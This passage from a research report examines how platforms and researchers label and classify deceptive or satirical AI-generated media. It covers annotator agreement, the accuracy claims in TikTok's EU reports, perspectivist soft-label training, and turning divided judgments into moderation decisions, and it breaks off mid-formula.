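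Two of the researchers independently rated these disagreements. They chose Gemma, Qwen, both or neither for which model had made the better decision and, separately, for which had supported its own decision better. Kappa was 0.27 for decisions and 0.25 for policy support, compared with 0.813 for the original labels. In one example, Gemma labelled a post containing a crude sexual insult involving Christ as intolerance, and Qwen labelled it as rude. One researcher accepted both answers, and the other preferred Gemma's.

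When Gemma labelled an image "sexual" and Qwen labelled it "porn", the researchers preferred Gemma's decision 89% of the time. But when the choice was between "rude" and "safe", they agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases. The kappas are low partly because the question was harder and had four possible answers. A second model could still be useful, because people often disagree about the same posts that two models do. A platform could send those posts to a person and ask for more context.

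None of Bluesky's nine main labels in this test covers deception. Telling rude posts from safe ones is probably the closest task to recognizing satire, since both depend on tone. The researchers judged each post without its thread, included no video or audio, and did not recruit professional moderators. The test therefore shows how models apply a written policy to a post's content, but does not directly estimate how they would handle an AI video with a satirical caption.

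### Training a model to follow a policy

A model may also ignore the policy it receives and rely on general ideas about what looks harmful. To avoid this, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained a small model on the same posts under policies that contradict each other. A broad hate speech policy might ban a remark that a narrow one allows, so the model could get both answers right only by using the text of the policy. For each topic, the researchers wrote one moderate policy and four stricter or looser ones, then made small edits to some of these, such as removing a protected group from a list.

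This training works only if each policy gives a clear answer for each post. To check that, the team used a method they call binocular labeling:

1. They wrote a policy and had a language model reword it without changing the meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that uses GPT-4, labelled the same posts under both wordings.
3. The team reviewed the posts whose labels differed and rewrote the policy to remove the ambiguity.
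4. They repeated this until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9.

Chakrabarti and colleagues describe the standard as agreement of at least 0.9 among people, but the procedure compares two sets of labels from the same software. It can detect unclear wording, but not a mistake that the software makes under both wordings, because the team set aside posts with matching labels. A policy could pass even if two people would often disagree about it.

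On the developers' own test data, CoPE scored an F1 of 0.91 for hate speech, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o, a much larger model. On an outside hate speech dataset, both scored 0.84. CoPE did worst on harassment, at 0.73, and the developers don't know whether the cause is inconsistent data or the difficulty of the topic. Its scores on the internal data may be somewhat inflated because the training and test labels came from the same process.

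Majumdar and colleagues found some support for training on varied policies. Llama Guard, a safety model trained on one fixed list of harms, reached an F1 of only 0.24 on random posts when given Bluesky's policy, while the general model Meta built it from reached 0.44. But a second safety model, designed to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts, so flexibility in training does not guarantee good results.

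For deceptive media, CoPE's most important design choices were to avoid policies that require judging whether a claim is true or what its author intended, and to use only English text. CoPE is therefore evidence that a model can apply clear rules about what a post says, but not that it can separate satire from deception.

### Comparing a model with the people it would replace

A classifier that agrees with human labels on 80% of posts would be poor if people agree with each other on 95%, and good if they agree on 75%. Researchers should therefore measure how well the classifier agrees with people, and how well people agree with each other, on the same posts and with the same statistic. The published Bluesky figures can't be compared this way because they are a kappa for the two researchers and F1 scores for the models.

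A reference label set by majority vote or adjudication contains fewer careless errors than one person's label. A model scored against a majority vote can therefore look better than an annotator compared with one colleague, even if the model is no better at the task.

The alternative annotator test, which Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed in 2025, compares a model and a person with the same group of annotators. It needs at least three annotators. The researcher leaves out one of them and checks, for each post, whether that person's label or the model's label better matches the labels of the remaining annotators. Suppose that on 100 posts, the two match equally well on 65, the model matches better on 20, and the person matches better on 15. The model then does at least as well as the person on 85 posts, and the person does at least as well as the model on 80. The researcher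 repeats this for every annotator and tests whether each difference could be due to chance. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The test allows the model a margin because software costs less than people. The suggested margin is 0.1 for a model that would replace crowd workers and 0.2 for one that would replace experts. With a margin of 0.2, a model could pass even if the expert did better on clearly more posts than the model did. That may be sensible for a researcher labelling a million posts to measure a trend. A platform that removes people's work on the basis of a single label should probably set the margin at zero.

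A model can also pass the test while being wrong. If all the annotators take a convincing fake for real footage, a model that makes the same mistake matches them perfectly. The test favors conventional answers too. If 60% of people consider a clip satire and 40% consider it deceptive, a model that always gives the majority view will match the other annotators more often than a person who sincerely considers the clip deceptive. Models trained on soft labels try to predict the split itself, and a test against single labels doesn't measure how well they do this.

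### How noisy labels limit a classifier's score

A classifier cannot match human labels perfectly if the labels contain mistakes. The trained annotators who applied the EU's definition gave the same answer about whether a post was a deepfake 84.3% of the time. Suppose every post has a correct answer, and each annotator is right with probability p, independently of the other and whatever the correct answer is. With two possible labels, they agree if both are right or both are wrong:

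p² + (1 − p)² = 0.843

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × 0.843 − 1))/2 ≈ 0.914

Each annotator is right about 91.4% of the time, so a perfect classifier would agree with either of them only about 91.4% of the time. A majority of three such annotators would be right 97.9% of the time. The table shows what classifiers of different quality would score if their errors were also independent.

| True accuracy of the classifier | Score against one annotator | Score against a majority of three |
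|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74.8% | 78.7% |
| 90% | 83.1% | 88.3% |
| 91.4% (same as an annotator) | 84.3% | 89.7% |
| 95% | 87.3% | 93.1% |
| 100% | 91.4% | 97.9% |

Errors in an annotator's labels shrink the measured differences between classifiers. Improving a classifier from 90% to perfect accuracy raises its score against one annotator by only about eight points. A classifier that scored 96% against one annotator would have to share some of that person's mistakes, perhaps because it was trained on that person's labels.

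The assumption of independent errors is doubtful, because convincing fakes tend to mislead everyone. Without it, the disagreement rate still sets an upper limit on the annotators' average accuracy. They disagreed on 15.7% of posts, and exactly one of them was right on each. If both were right on all the others, their average accuracy would be 84.3% plus half of 15.7%, or about 92.2%. A perfect classifier's average agreement with the two annotators could be no higher than that. Every mistake the annotators share lowers the limit, and the number of shared mistakes cannot be calculated from the agreement rate.

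The assumption that a correct answer exists matters more. It is reasonable for questions about a clip's origin, but people may disagree about whether a clip is satire because they define satire differently, without either side being mistaken.

The same 84.3% agreement could also arise if everyone agreed on 68.6% of posts and opinion were evenly divided on the other 31.4%. Two annotators would then agree on all the clear posts and half of the divided ones. The best possible classifier would match one annotator at the same rate, so its limit would be 84.3%, not 91.4%. A classifier that scores 84% could therefore be no better than one fallible annotator, or could already be as good as the labels allow. Researchers can tell these situations apart by asking many people about each post, but not by asking only two.

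### TikTok's claim that 97.6% of automated decisions were correct

In its EU report for July to December 2025, TikTok stated that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions had been "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today (2026). Software made 93.8% of the decisions to act on violating content, without human review, and TikTok removed about 112 million items. If the 97.6% figure is right, software wrongly removed around 2.5 million items in those six months.

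TikTok's sentence leaves out who confirmed the decisions and how they chose which ones to check, but the company's older definitions offer some clues. In its September 2023 report, TikTok based its measure of automated moderation on the outcomes of user appeals. In its report for the last quarter of that year, it defined accuracy as the share of videos and ads for which the original decision was "upheld or maintained", and put it at 98.6%. A removal that nobody appeals is presumably "maintained", so this definition would count it as accurate even if it was a mistake. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025.

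The figure for late 2025 may come from a different method, because new EU templates for transparency reports took effect that July. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first reports that used them. The templates call for accuracy, precision and recall, and the 97.6% is TikTok's precision.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
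|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy is nearly useless here because most posts break no rule. YouTube reported that its software was 98.9% accurate but caught almost none of the violations. A system could reach that accuracy by leaving nearly everything up. TikTok's accuracy is lower than both its precision and its recall, which is possible only if the calculation includes almost no posts that the software correctly left up. For example, if software removes 938 of 1,000 violations and also removes 23 harmless posts, its precision is 97.6% and its recall is 93.8%. If the harmless posts that stayed up are not counted, its accuracy is 938/1,023, or 91.7%, almost exactly TikTok's figure.

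TikTok's recall also equals the share of violating content that software handled without human review. If TikTok used that share as its recall, the figure covers only violations that TikTok eventually found, so a fake that got past both the software and the moderators would not count as a miss.

*The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* calls the accuracy indicators published under the EU's rules so far "essentially meaningless". Its author, Davy, argues that platforms can measure precision and recall properly, because they can see all the activity on their services and have people judge a sample. The three new figures are an improvement only if they come from such a sample. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok reported about 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, but the EU's public database contains only 169 million for the same period.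 They also found that TikTok broke down its accuracy figures by country, although the rules require a breakdown by language.

Reinstatements provide another rough comparison. ITWeb reports that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in one quarter and later reinstated 8.36 million, or 4.8%. That is twice the 2.4% error rate the EU figure implies. The worldwide total includes removals by people and covers different countries, so the two figures don't strictly conflict, but the gap needs an explanation.

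Even a sound figure for overall precision would reveal little about precision on deceptive media. TikTok's 170,680 EU removals under its policy on edited and AI-generated media in late 2025 were only about 0.15% of all its removals there. If software were wrong about all of them, overall precision would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points. Outsiders can't isolate these videos in the EU database either, because TikTok never used the category "synthetic media" there.

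TikTok's appeal figures suggest that its software and moderators did much worse on AI media than on content overall. TikTok reversed about 19% of its removals under its AI media policy. By its 2023 definition, those removals were therefore about 81% accurate, compared with the 97.6% it reported for automated decisions on all content, although the 81% includes removals by people.

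## Perspectivist annotation methods and their results

Researchers who score a classifier against one label per post assume that each post has one right answer. Those who use perspectivist annotation keep every annotator's label and train or test the classifier on all of them. Recent experiments suggest that this often helps a classifier predict how people's labels will divide, but seldom helps it predict a single label more accurately. Most of these experiments used short texts, not images or video.

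### The weak and strong versions

In 2015, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty disputed the idea that each item has a single truth in their work on crowdsourced labels. They argued that annotators often disagree because the item is ambiguous rather than because someone made a mistake. In 2020, Valerio Basile criticized the use of "gold standard" labels for subjective tasks. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) then proposed "data perspectivism", with a weak and a strong version, in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*.

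Researchers who follow the weak version of perspectivism collect several labels per item and combine them into one that should be more accurate than a single annotator's. Those who follow the strong version keep all the labels through training and testing. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, explains the reasoning behind the strong version with political images. There is a right answer to whether a photograph shows a crowd, but there may be several valid answers to whether it gives a favorable impression, and in that case researchers should measure the spread of answers.

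Origin, one of the four questions about a clip, fits the weak version of perspectivism because it has a true answer. Realism and effect fit the strong version better, because a majority vote discards the evidence that a clip fooled some people. Labels for effect are good evidence of this only if annotators say whether the clip misled them, rather than whether they think it would mislead others.

When annotators split 60–40 on whether the maker of a piece of media meant to deceive, the split may mean only that the motive was hard to guess, not that the maker was 60% deceptive. If they split because they define satire differently, the disagreement is worth keeping in the labels.

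Low agreement alone does not show which version applies. Basile and colleagues cite research in which pathologists grading ovarian tumors reached a kappa of only 0.25, even though they were trying to establish a fact about each tumor.

### Combining labels into one

Suppose ten annotators judge a photorealistic video of a finance minister taxing garden gnomes. Six call it deceptive and four call it satire. A majority vote records "deceptive" and drops the four satire labels.

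Basile and colleagues describe a stricter rule, in which researchers ask at least 12 people and keep the majority label only if the majority is statistically significant. At the usual 5% level, 12 people would have to split at least 10 to 2, and 10 people at least 9 to 1. Researchers who followed this rule would discard the gnome video and many of the clips that make satire hard to moderate.

Another option is to give reliable annotators more weight. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method starts with provisional labels, such as majority votes, and estimates how often each annotator departs from them. It then gives more weight to annotators who seldom do, updates the labels, and repeats until the labels settle. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 papers, Xu and Jurgens (2026) note that such models attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators rather than to ambiguous items.

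That assumption is reasonable for origin. But if most people miss a convincing fake, as the crowd workers in the study by Soprano and colleagues often did, the software may give less weight to the few who spotted it.

### Training on a soft label

A classifier usually gives a probability, here called q, that a clip is deceptive. During training, software adjusts the classifier to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far q is from a target t. The most common choice is cross-entropy:

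L = −[t ln q + (1 − t) ln(1 − q)]

With a majority label, the target for the gnome video is 1. With a soft label, it is 0.6.

| Classifier's probability of "deceptive" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.916 | 0.754 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.848 |

Under the majority label, the loss keeps falling as q approaches 1, so training pushes the classifier toward certainty about a clip that four in ten people read differently. Under the soft label, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.673 when q matches the split at 0.60, and it nearly triples if q rises to 0.99.

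Sirotkina describes switching to soft labels as a one-line change in existing software. Researchers can get the same average loss without soft labels by putting ten copies of a video in the training data, six labelled deceptive and four labelled satire.

A soft label is an estimate. If six of ten people call a clip deceptive, the share of the population they come from who would do so could plausibly be from 31% to 83%. With only three annotators, the label can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1.

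A single probability of 0.5 can also mean either that a classifier predicts an evenly divided audience or that it is uncertain what the audience will say. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, built a model that separates the two. It predicts how many of five annotators will say yes, using one value for which way the item leans and another for how firmly it leans.

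The test used 1,482 tweets about vaccination and immigration. Annotators decided whether each tweet contained an enthymeme, an argument that leaves a premise or conclusion unstated and can lead readers to accept a false claim without noticing it. Every fine-tuned language model reached an F1 of only about 0.67, whether it was trained on majority labels or soft labels. The new model, which kept the annotators' disagreement, did no better on F1 but matched the spread of their votes more closely than the model trained on majority labels.

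### Modelling each annotator

A soft label records how many people gave each answer but not who they were. In Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran's *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), the model learns each annotator's habits separately:

1. A shared language model turns the post into a list of 768 numbers.
2. A small extra layer for each annotator, called a head, uses those numbers to predict that annotator's label.
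3. In training, the software adds up the losses for the annotators who labelled the post and ignores the others.
4. For a new post, every head makes a prediction, and the majority of the heads gives a single label if the user needs one.

One reason to keep individual annotators' labels is that majority labels can contradict each other. Suppose two nearly identical parody newscasts go to different panels of three, and most of one panel chooses "deceptive" while most of the other chooses "satire". A classifier trained on the majority labels would then get conflicting labels for nearly the same content, even though every annotator was consistent.

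Davani and colleagues tested the heads on seven yes-or-no tasks, one on hate speech and six on emotions. The heads predicted the majority label at least as well as a model trained on majority labels. Disagreement among the heads also tracked disagreement among the annotators better than standard estimates of model uncertainty did. The hate speech data suited the method because its 18 annotators had each labelled about 4,800 posts.

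Separate heads become impractical with thousands of annotators who label a few posts each. Other models learn an embedding for each annotator, a short list of numbers that captures how the person tends to label, and combine it with a representation of the post. People who label alike end up with similar embeddings, so their labels help the model make predictions for someone with only 20 labels. Xu and Jurgens call this sharing of information "partial pooling" and find that the most successful models use it.

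A compromise that uses fewer resources is to group annotators who tend to agree and train one output for each group. In *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), such models outperformed both models trained on majority votes and models of individual annotators on several subjective text tasks.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used embeddings to simulate juries. Its data contained 107,620 social media comments, with five ratings each from a pool of 17,280 people who had given their gender, race, politics and other details. A user first chooses the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men. The software draws matching annotators from the pool, predicts how each would rate a new comment they have not seen, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median result.

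If 60% of a large pool would call the gnome video deceptive, a random jury of 12 would have a majority for "deceptive" about two thirds of the time, tie 18%, and favor satire 16%. The median alone would not show this variation, so the software also reports how often juries reached each outcome.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for detecting toxic comments. The juries included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original data implied, and they changed 14% of the classifications. The choice of jurors therefore matters, but the study had no independent standard for judging whether the new classifications were better. There is more direct evidence for the model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings, which were off by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

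### Scoring without a single right answer

Researchers score these models in two main ways. Soft scoring compares the predicted split of annotators' labels with the actual split. The simplest measure, Manhattan distance, adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual share for each label, so it runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2. Individual scoring counts how often the model predicted the wrong label for a particular annotator. The two methods can give very different results for the gnome video.

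| Prediction for the ten annotators | Manhattan distance | Wrong individual labels |
|---|---|---|
| All ten say "deceptive" | 0.8 | 40% |
| Six say "deceptive", and the model picks the right six | 0 | 0% |
| Six say "deceptive", but the model picks them at random | 0 | 48% on average |

The last model predicts the split exactly but has no information about who holds which view. It predicts individual judgments less accurately than a model that always predicts the majority view. This is acceptable for researchers who want to know how many viewers a clip would mislead, but simulating a jury with chosen members requires accurate individual predictions.

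For ratings on a scale, such as one from 1 (a plain joke) to 6 (plain deception), researchers often use Wasserstein distance, which counts a prediction of 5 as a smaller mistake than a prediction of 1 when the true answer is 6. Cross-entropy is less suitable for comparing finished models, partly because one confident mistake can dominate the average, and the loss is infinite if a model gives zero probability to an answer that somebody chose.

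### Results from the 2025 contest

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third Learning with Disagreements contest, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. The contest used four text datasets, covering sarcasm, irony, paraphrase, and whether one statement follows from another. The baseline in the table always gives the most frequent answer in the training data. Lower scores are better, and only scores of the same type within a row are comparable.

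| Dataset | Annotators | Soft score, best / baseline | Individual score, best / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.746 / 1.170 | 0.156 / 0.239 |
| Irony | 506 | 0.422 / 0.518 | 0.289 / 0.316 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.983 / 3.231 | 0.080 / 0.362 |
| Inference | 4 | 0.233 / 0.595 | 0.124 / 0.345 |

Irony and sarcasm are the closest to satire, because a reader has to notice that the writer does not mean the words literally. On irony, the best system predicted 28.9% of individual labels wrongly, compared with 31.6% for the baseline, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline. The gains on sarcasm were larger.

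The large gains on the last two datasets are less relevant to platforms. The same four people labelled every item in each of these datasets and explained their labels, and the leading systems used those explanations. A platform would have no explanations for a post that nobody had annotated yet.

The winning team trained a language model on more than 40 other datasets with a lot of disagreement, then showed it examples of each annotator's earlier labels. The top four teams all took some account of who the annotators were. That result may not carry over to new annotators, because every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data.

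### Results from 2026

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) trained 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and measured the error for each annotator. They also calculated how often other annotators gave the same text a different label from that annotator's. Error rose by 0.025 (95% interval 0.016 to 0.033) for each standard deviation of extra disagreement. For a model that gives only yes-or-no answers, that is about 2.5 more mistakes per 100 labels.

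Models designed to preserve minority views therefore tend to be least accurate for the people who hold those views. Some of this error is unavoidable, because a person who clicks at random often disagrees with others, and no model can predict their labels. The study relied on the datasets' creators to screen out invalid labels, so it cannot separate such people from sincere dissenters.

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, compared the training methods. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect judged whether its comments were sexist. All three agreed on 65.9% of the comments (Fleiss' kappa 0.53). Bazaid and Zubiaga then trained two Arabic language models in three ways. The table shows the average results of training and testing on one dialect at a time. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores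 for sexist and non-sexist comments, measured against the majority label.

| Training method | Macro-F1 | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.751 | 0.508 |
| Soft label | 0.751 | 0.486 |
| One head per annotator | 0.755 | 0.470 |

Neither alternative clearly changed Macro-F1 in any of 16 comparisons with majority-label training. Manhattan distance clearly improved in only four of the 16 and clearly worsened in one. Most of these changes were on the Egyptian comments.

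Soft labels also usually brought predictions closer to the annotators' labels on comments that split the three annotators, but further away on comments where all three agreed. This would happen if the models became less confident about everything. A better test is whether a model can distinguish contested comments from unanimous ones. Given one of each, the best model identified the contested comment 67% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a simple model based on word frequencies achieved 59% to 60%. A platform that used this signal to send posts to human reviewers would miss many of the disputed ones.

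Results for large language models varied by model. Bazaid and Zubiaga asked GPT-5.6 Terra how many of the three annotators had called a comment sexist, instead of asking for its own verdict. This lowered its Manhattan distance across all three dialects from 0.467 to 0.398 and raised its Macro-F1 from 0.799 to 0.809. The same change lowered Macro-F1 in 15 of 16 tests of four smaller Arabic models.

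The individual labels still helped explain mistakes. The errors Bazaid and Zubiaga examined included 19 derogatory generalizations about women that the majority had labeled not sexist. One annotator had labeled 14 of them sexist, but scoring against the majority penalizes a model for flagging those comments as much as for flagging comments that nobody considered sexist.

### Careless labels

Critics object that treating every label as a perspective also preserves labels that result from slips, boredom or random clicking. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers to the same items about 25% of the time. If the question has two answers and the inconsistency comes from random slips, each label has about a 15% chance of being a slip. Ten annotators who all considered a clip satire would then give ten matching labels only about a fifth of the time, and otherwise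 the soft label would show a disagreement that did not exist.

Researchers can reduce this problem by checking for it. Bazaid and Zubiaga hid 450 comments with clear answers among the others, and annotators got 95% to 100% of them right. They also repeated 96 comments in later sessions, and annotators matched their earlier labels 93% of the time. By the same calculation, this implies a slip rate of about 3%, at which ten like-minded annotators would agree fully about 70% of the time.

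Even so, the three Moroccan annotators called between 33% and 55% of the comments sexist. They made so few errors on the hidden comments that they probably drew the line in different places. The checks can't confirm this, because they used clear cases rather than comments near the line. For AI satire, researchers could repeat borderline clips as well, to distinguish annotators who consistently call the gnome video satire from those who keep changing their answer and may not have a settled view.

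### Few labels per person

Most crowd workers label too few items for a model to learn much about them. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) describes earlier work on moral judgments in which researchers trained separate classifiers on subsets of annotators. Predictions for individual annotators varied considerably, partly because each had provided little data.

Lowmanstone and colleagues expected the same problem but found no significant sign of it. Prediction error was almost the same for annotators who had labelled a smaller share of the texts, with a difference of 0.001 per standard deviation (95% interval −0.001 to 0.003). Several of their algorithms share information between annotators, which may explain why their result differs from that of the separate classifiers. However, the finding is a correlation, because they did not delete labels to see whether predictions got worse. Every annotator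 also had at least one label in the training data.

### Demographic groups standing in for individuals

A model may predict a person's label from their age, sex or race, and so treat a group average as that person's opinion. Xu and Jurgens warn that this is an ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring facts about individuals from facts about their group. When a model has little data on a group, it may also rely on stereotypes.

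The evidence on whether such details help is mixed. In the 2025 contest, the winning team's model improved a lot with annotators' earlier labels but barely with demographic information, while another team's model improved when it included nationality and ethnicity. *Learning Moral Diversity* cites research suggesting that gains from this kind of information often come from learning individual habits rather than group patterns.

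One reply is to model individuals and use groups only to choose among them, as Gordon and colleagues did, so that two women on a simulated jury can vote differently. Another is that some questions are about groups. For the European Commission's deepfake test, for example, it is useful to know what share of elderly viewers believe a clip, provided nobody uses that figure to guess what a particular viewer thinks.

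Sirotkina's classifier predicts which of two groups will rate a new image more favorably. It was trained on about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images by 5,575 American adults. It makes predictions for several identities at once, because an image may divide people by party but not by gender, or the reverse. The ratings measured how favorably people saw an image, not whether they believed it.

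### What a dataset on deceptive AI media would need

No public dataset of AI media appears to include several people's individual judgments of whether each clip is deceptive or satirical. Soprano and colleagues collected judgments only about authenticity. X's Community Notes come closer because they include two satire fields, but the writers choose which posts to judge and may have read one another's notes.

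A useful dataset would record:

- a code for each annotator that stays the same across clips, so that a model can learn individual habits
- separate answers on origin, realism, effect and intent, with the exact wording of each question
- whether annotators gave their own view or applied a written rule
- what each annotator saw, including the caption, the account, any AI label and whether the sound was on
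- each annotator's confidence, with room for more than one label and for "none of these", as Basile and colleagues recommend
- the labels from before any discussion, along with repeated clips and clips with known answers
- relevant background, such as age and experience with AI tools, if annotators consent

Researchers would also have to choose between labeling more clips and collecting more opinions per clip. With money for 10,000 judgments, they could collect 10 each on 1,000 clips or 50 each on 200. Ten judgments give a rough soft label, which is often enough for training. Fifty give a more precise estimate, which is better for testing whether a model can predict how an audience divides. If 30 of 50 people called a clip deceptive, for example, the plausible range for the share of the whole audience who would agree is 46% to 72%.

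The test data should include people whose labels the model has never seen, since a platform's audience consists almost entirely of such people. It should also record the date of each judgment. Viewers may get better at recognizing AI video, or the video may get harder to recognize, so a 60–40 split from one year may not describe the audience in the next.

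## From a range of judgments to one enforcement decision

A platform that knows 60% of viewers would call the gnome video deceptive still has to decide whether to leave it up, label it or take it down. In the EU it must also give the maker a reason, and the maker would find "six in ten people thought so" hard to contest on appeal. Perspectivist data show how people's judgments differ, but the platform needs some further principle to choose an action. It could also ignore the differences, on the grounds that moderators apply rules rather than vote.

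### The argument that disagreement is error

The case for ignoring the division has four steps:

1. A platform enforces rules that it has written, whatever its moderators or users personally think.
2. Each post either breaks a given rule or doesn't.
3. If two people give different answers about the same post, one of them must be wrong.
4. A platform should correct wrong answers, not train a classifier on them.

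The best evidence for this view comes from *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021). It distinguishes descriptive annotation, which asks annotators for their own view, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply a belief that somebody has written down. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a platform training a classifier on its own policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets are neither, because their makers never decided which they wanted.

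They assigned 60 annotators at random to three groups, and all three groups judged the same 200 Twitter posts.

| Group | Question | Extra guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel the post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

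Judging from the figures, about four fifths of the answers in every group were the same label, so the rarity of the other label can't explain the gap in kappa. The control group, which had the short definition, agreed no more than the people who gave their personal view, and the two groups tended to split on the same posts. TikTok's ban on AI media that is "misleading about matters of public importance" is closer in length to the short definition than to the detailed guidelines, so moderators would need much fuller internal instructions to apply it consistently.

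Even detailed rules may produce less agreement outside an experiment. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), trained native speakers applied Twitter's written policy to tweets and reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.50. They chose among three categories instead of two, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The first author then rechecked every tweet that anyone had marked as hateful, so in practice one person decided what the policy meant.

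Röttger and colleagues accept that a platform must enforce one belief, but they say that people may disagree under prescriptive annotation either because someone misapplied the guidelines or because the guidelines were inadequate. Correcting the annotator fixes only the first problem. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) shows how to tell the two apart. The researchers built a model of each annotator's apparent rules for judging chatbot answers, then compared it with a model of the reference labels. Some annotators had misunderstood what they were supposed to judge and needed clearer instructions. Others called an answer unsafe when the chatbot deflected a problematic remark without objecting to it. The policy was unclear about whether deflection was enough, so the researchers recommended changing it.

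No guideline covers every post, so the second step of the argument also fails for some posts. When a rule doesn't cover a post, the post neither breaks nor complies with it until someone with authority extends the rule. The Oversight Board did this when it decided how Meta's harassment policy applied to false depictions of a private person's conduct. Before that decision, two careful moderators could have given different answers without either being wrong.

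### Judging features and judging violations

A platform might try to avoid hard judgments by asking annotators only for facts and applying the rule mechanically. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms*, using invented codes for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they showed 2,000 images or text snippets to paid online workers, with 20 workers per item in each of two conditions.

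- **Feature condition.** Workers said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a worker reported any of the three.
- **Violation condition.** Workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and chose the features that justified their answer.

Workers' answers in the feature condition produced more violations under all four codes, although the two methods should give the same result because the rule depends only on the features. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For meals, the two conditions gave significantly different answers on 38% of all items and 63% of contentious ones. Telling workers in the feature condition what the judgment was about, such as whether clothes suited an office, did not close the gap.

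Classifiers trained on the feature labels were also harsher. They wrongly flagged more items and predicted people's direct judgments of violations less accurately. Corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels reduced accuracy by about as much. For comments, switching a small language model to violation labels improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a much larger model trained on feature labels improved accuracy by only 2.1%.

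Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that workers gave items the benefit of the doubt when finding a violation might harm someone, but they leave open whether that is the correct way to judge. They also use "descriptive" more broadly than Röttger and colleagues do. In Balagopalan's terms, both of Röttger's main groups were describing a post, because neither had to decide whether someone had broken a platform's rule.

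Like the feature condition, the codebook that Rijsbosch and colleagues wrote for the EU's deepfake definition used a fixed formula to turn annotators' answers into a verdict. Annotators also had to answer "yes" when in doubt, rather than give the maker the benefit of the doubt. This was reasonable for counting unlabelled deepfakes, but a classifier trained on those labels would probably remove more posts than moderators who knew that a "yes" would take down someone's work.

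The way a rule combines features also matters. If people wrongly see each absent feature 5% of the time, independently, a rule violated by any one of three features will flag 14% of compliant items. The EU test requires all four criteria, so errors tend to clear posts. If people independently miss each criterion 5% of the time, they will clear 19% of real deepfakes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that feature labels would be harsher under every rule. It also excluded features that depend on a person's intent, so it provides no direct evidence on satire.

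### Rules that depend on viewers

The argument that disagreement is error is strongest for rules about a post's content, such as a ban on a listed slur. But the EU's deepfake test, its lighter duty for "evidently" satirical works and Meta's "High Risk" label all depend on how viewers understand the post. If four in ten viewers see the gnome video as a joke and six in ten believe it, a moderator needs to know about that split to apply such a rule.

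A platform can therefore use both kinds of annotation in one decision. It first asks a sample of viewers a descriptive question, such as whether they thought the minister had really announced the tax. It then asks moderators a prescriptive question, whether the rule applies when that many viewers believed it. Disagreement among viewers is evidence about the clip's effect. If moderators disagree when they have the same survey result, the rule is unclear or one of them misread it.

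This only works if the rule states how many confused viewers are too many, which the European Commission's guidelines don't. A platform could choose a number, but it would then be interpreting the law. The sampled viewers also have to resemble the audience the rule covers. A sample of young adults who use AI tools every day can't show whether elderly viewers would believe the clip.

A poll of viewers is weak evidence of what a poster intended, so it doesn't help much with rules about intent. Even if 60% of raters think the comedian meant to fool people, a moderator would learn more from the account's history.

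### Milder action when views divide

A platform can also match the severity of its action to the division of opinion. Suppose p is the probability that a post is deceptive. If the platform acts, it risks acting wrongly, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_fp, where c_fp is the cost of acting against a post that isn't deceptive. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × c_fn, where c_fn is the cost of missing a deceptive post. Acting is cheaper when

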